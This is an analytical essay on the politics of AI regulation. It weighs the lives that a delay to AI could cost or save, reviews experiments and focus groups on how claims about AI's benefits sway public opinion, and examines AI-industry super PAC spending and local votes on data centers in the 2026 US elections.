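The disagreement over delaying AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that chance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI will eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A two-year delay then means 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If developers use those years to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 4 percent, the delay saves 80 million lives on average, four times as many as it loses. If they reduce it only to 4.9 percent, the delay saves 8 million and isn't worth it. If the chance was only 0.2 percent to begin with, even making AI perfectly safe would save just 16 million, so anyone who thinks the danger is that small should oppose the delay.

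The harm done by caution also depends on whether it delays the cures or prevents them. Patients who die during a two-year delay never get the cure, but everyone who falls ill later still does. A rule that prevented the cures entirely would lead to 10 million more deaths every year.

| Effect of the rule | Lives lost to disease | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
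| Cures arrive two weeks late | About 385,000 | 0.005 percentage points |
| Cures arrive two years late | 20 million | 0.25 percentage points |
| Cures never arrive (first 50 years only) | 500 million | 6.25 percentage points |

A law that requires companies to test and report causes a delay much closer to two weeks than to forever, though opponents of regulation often talk as if the choice were between AI and no cures at all. Even 385,000 deaths is probably too high an estimate for such a law, because new drugs spend years in clinical trials and a model released two weeks late might not delay any of them. But a delay saves nobody if it doesn't make AI safer, and it might not if a less careful developer used the time to take the lead. This is one reason people who promise cures so often mention China as well.

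Averages also hide who takes the risk. A patient with an incurable cancer might reasonably accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in exchange for a cure, but can't accept it on behalf of a healthy 20-year-old.

### Better mammograms

AI already has some medical benefits, and its use in breast cancer screening is one of the best tested. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. Researchers there randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard screening or to screening in which software rated each image's risk, so that most low-risk images needed only one radiologist. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, with no increase in false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

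Cancers diagnosed between screenings were also 12 percent less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial hasn't shown that fewer women died, and some of the extra cancers might never have done any harm. Still, finding more cancers with less work is a gain, and the evidence for it is much better than for most claims about AI.

But this gain is a poor reason not to regulate frontier developers. The software only reads mammograms, and neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have applied to it. A country could stop training larger general-purpose models and still keep its better mammograms. The frontier companies can answer that general-purpose models will speed up all of medicine. The models' rapid progress makes that plausible, but nobody has yet tested it in a trial as large as the mammography one, which had 106,000 patients.

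### Experiments with good news

Researchers have also tested whether good news about AI persuades people. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either a short text about AI and the environment or nothing. The positive text reported an estimate that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent if the country also adopted efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative text warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. It made hardly any difference whether participants were told the information came from a scientist or a news article.

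Participants then gave their opinions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each text moved the average answer.

| Opinion | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +21 | −29 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4 (may be chance) | +5 |
| The government should subsidize AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15 | −6 |

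The abstract reports that the positive text lowered support for regulation, but the effect is not statistically significant at the usual threshold when both versions of the text are combined. Even if the effect is real, it is small: people who read nothing averaged 42 on the question about stricter rules, and the positive text would have lowered that to about 37, still clearly in favor. That makes sense, because someone can believe that AI will save energy and also want rules for the companies that build it.

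People who read the negative text also expected AI to be worse for humanity in general, while the positive text had no clear effect on that opinion. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the positive text was about buildings and the negative text was about AI more broadly.

An experiment from May 2024 used longer messages on a wider range of subjects. About 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of roughly 400 words. One version promised better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer public places and personalized teaching. The other described what could go wrong in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article increased support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the worrying one reduced it by 0.67 points. The worrying article also increased support for federal regulation. The hopeful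 article did not reduce that support, although the researchers had expected it to.

Shorter messages have smaller effects. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who saw no message, 59 percent among those who read a sentence about social progress and 55 percent among those who read one about danger. Adding pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

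Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closest to testing an election campaign. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed most of them a statement by a fictional politician. An optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. A pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. A third mentioned both possibilities and made both promises. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they paid it much closer attention than most people pay to a political advertisement.

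Among people given no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement reduced that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one increased it by 6.7 points. The statement that covered both sides increased it by 4 points, which suggests that a company's promises would not cancel out its critics' warnings.

The optimistic statement did have one effect that would suit the industry. Battiston and colleagues invited participants to sign one of three real online petitions, and people who had read the optimistic statement were 3 points less likely to agree to sign any. Most of the drop was for the pessimistic petition, and they were no more willing to sign the optimistic one. Fewer active opponents may be enough for a company that wants Congress to do nothing, even without enthusiastic supporters.

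None of these effects on policy preferences seems to have lasted. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, which statement they had read no longer made a difference. The researchers could have missed a small effect in the smaller sample, and Donald Trump had been elected in the meantime, but a campaign evidently can't rely on voters to remember promises it makes only once.

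These experiments probably understate how persuasive the benefit argument can be, because none of them tested a promise to cure cancer. But they attributed the claims about benefits to scientists, journalists or politicians, and a company praising its own product might be less persuasive.

### Focus groups before and after the Hugging Face story

Stronger promises didn't do well either when the research firm Engagious tested them in July and August 2026. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. One script promised rapid improvements in health, lifespans, food production and the economy. Participants disbelieved many of these claims. They doubted that AI would solve the problem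 of its own energy use and didn't see it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

Engagious was looking for messages in favor of safety rules and called the optimistic script the "opposition" script, so it had little reason to write the best case for AI. An advertising agency working for OpenAI might have written a stronger one.

The script in favor of safety rules changed between the two rounds. In July it quoted warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious told the story of the Hugging Face break-in instead. The story horrified many participants, and the August groups took seriously dangers that the July groups had dismissed as speculation.

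The break-in may well have made the difference, since a real event is harder to dismiss than a businessman's prediction. But focus groups are small, and because participants weren't randomly assigned to a version, those who heard about the break-in may already have been easier to convince. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. The August version, for example, included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction.

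The July groups had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophes. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring a way to switch off an AI system in a crisis. Even if the industry convinced people that AI won't destroy the world, it might still face demands for regulation, because people also complained about jobs, children and privacy.

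### Leading the Future and Public First Action

Two networks of super PACs spent money from the AI industry on the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with national rules that override state laws. It threatened to spend heavily against candidates whose policies would "stifle innovation", help China win or "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. The threat combined the argument about racing China with the argument about AI's benefits, but it was aimed at politicians rather than voters.

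*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, reported that Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Its opponent, the nonprofit Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and had received $40 million from Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February, it said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave the group millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections. This condition doesn't achieve much, because the group can spend more of its other money on elections.

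Each network ran one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, under names such as Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that these generic names hid the groups' connection to the AI industry. By April, the groups had spent more than $2.8 million to support at least seven congressional candidates in Texas.

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs also praised or criticized Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach.

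Voters learned nothing from these advertisements about AI's benefits or dangers. A super PAC's purpose is to elect friendly politicians, and the most effective advertisement for that may be about something else. The industry had enough money to advertise a promise to cure cancer nationwide, so its strategists may have doubted that the promise would win votes, but its absence doesn't prove that it tested badly. Cryptocurrency companies used the same approach, according to White (2026) in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. Public First Action also avoided the subject of AI, although polls suggested that most voters agreed with the group.

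Some Democratic candidates did talk about the technology industry, mainly to attack it. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats' advertisements called for holding the industry accountable, compared with two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. One Democratic advertisement attacked a North Carolina Republican for having the support of an AI super PAC, treating the industry's money as a reason to vote against its candidates. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and its count includes many advertisements about electricity bills and corruption that have little to do with AI safety. But campaigns usually test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so the number of advertisements suggests that attacking the industry tested well.

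### How the candidates did

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge, and more than two-fifths of it went toward supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Stan's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is very weak evidence of whether Democrats in Manhattan wanted AI companies regulated. Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's defeat, and Nathan Calvin, who works for an advocacy group that favors regulation, told Axios that the super PAC probably knew it wasn't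 responsible (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)).

The same month, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won a contest for a Utah state Senate seat. He had proposed an AI transparency bill, resisted White House pressure to drop it and attacked AI super PACs during his campaign. After the June primaries, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

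Leading the Future could point to a much better record. By the summer, 25 of the 26 candidates it backed in completed primaries had won. But a super PAC can easily produce such a record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

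In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates supported by crypto or AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Most of the super PACs' money, however, came from the crypto industry. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

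Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. Both may be partly right, but the pattern looks more like a bad year for Republicans, since Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in places where nobody was arguing about AI. Stan reports that in the closest races most Republicans supported by either network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, the Republicans supported by Public First should have done better than those supported by Leading the Future.

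South Carolina hadn't elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998, so Andrews's victory could mean that her attack on data centers was very effective or that voters were very tired of Republicans. Telling which would require comparing the swing there with the swing in similar states where data centers weren't an issue. Even that comparison would show more about voters' views on electricity bills than about whether they believe AI will cure diseases, since neither candidate's victory depended on that belief.

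### Forty-one votes on data centers

On the same day, voters in towns, counties and cities across 10 states decided directly on part of the industry's plans, through 41 measures to restrict data centers. By CNBC's count, they sided against data centers on every measure except one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

The argument for data centers was that they would bring local jobs and tax revenue. A large data center can employ more than a thousand workers during construction, but usually no more than a few hundred once it is running. Tax revenue is often the better reason to want one. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else in the world, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from them and has cut homeowners' tax rates. Other places get less, because many states attract data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax.

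Opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The worry about bills is well founded in some regions. A data center can use as much electricity as a city, and if the utility spreads the cost of new power stations and lines over all its customers, households pay part of it. In 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, the electricity market serving 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's costs to demand from data centers. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay rates high enough to cover its data centers' power costs. If every company did so and regulators enforced it, much of the objection about bills would disappear.

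The strain a data center puts on local water depends on its design. Some evaporate large amounts of water to cool their computers, which is a serious problem in a dry county. Others recirculate the water and use much less, but may need more electricity.

Opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41 votes, but they usually put such measures on the ballot themselves, and they have most reason to do so where they expect to win. Places that welcomed a data center, or never had the chance to host one, mostly didn't vote on the subject. The results are good evidence that many communities would rather have lower bills or more water than the jobs and taxes on offer, but they can't show what the whole country would choose.

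Local votes on data centers are even weaker evidence of whether voters believe the promise of cures. If Altman is right that more computing power means more medical discoveries, the whole world will share them, while the people who live near a data center will put up with the noise and any increase in their bills. A town that rejects a data center would still get a new cancer drug as long as another town accepted one, so a resident could believe the predictions in *Machines of Loving Grace* and still vote against a data center nearby.
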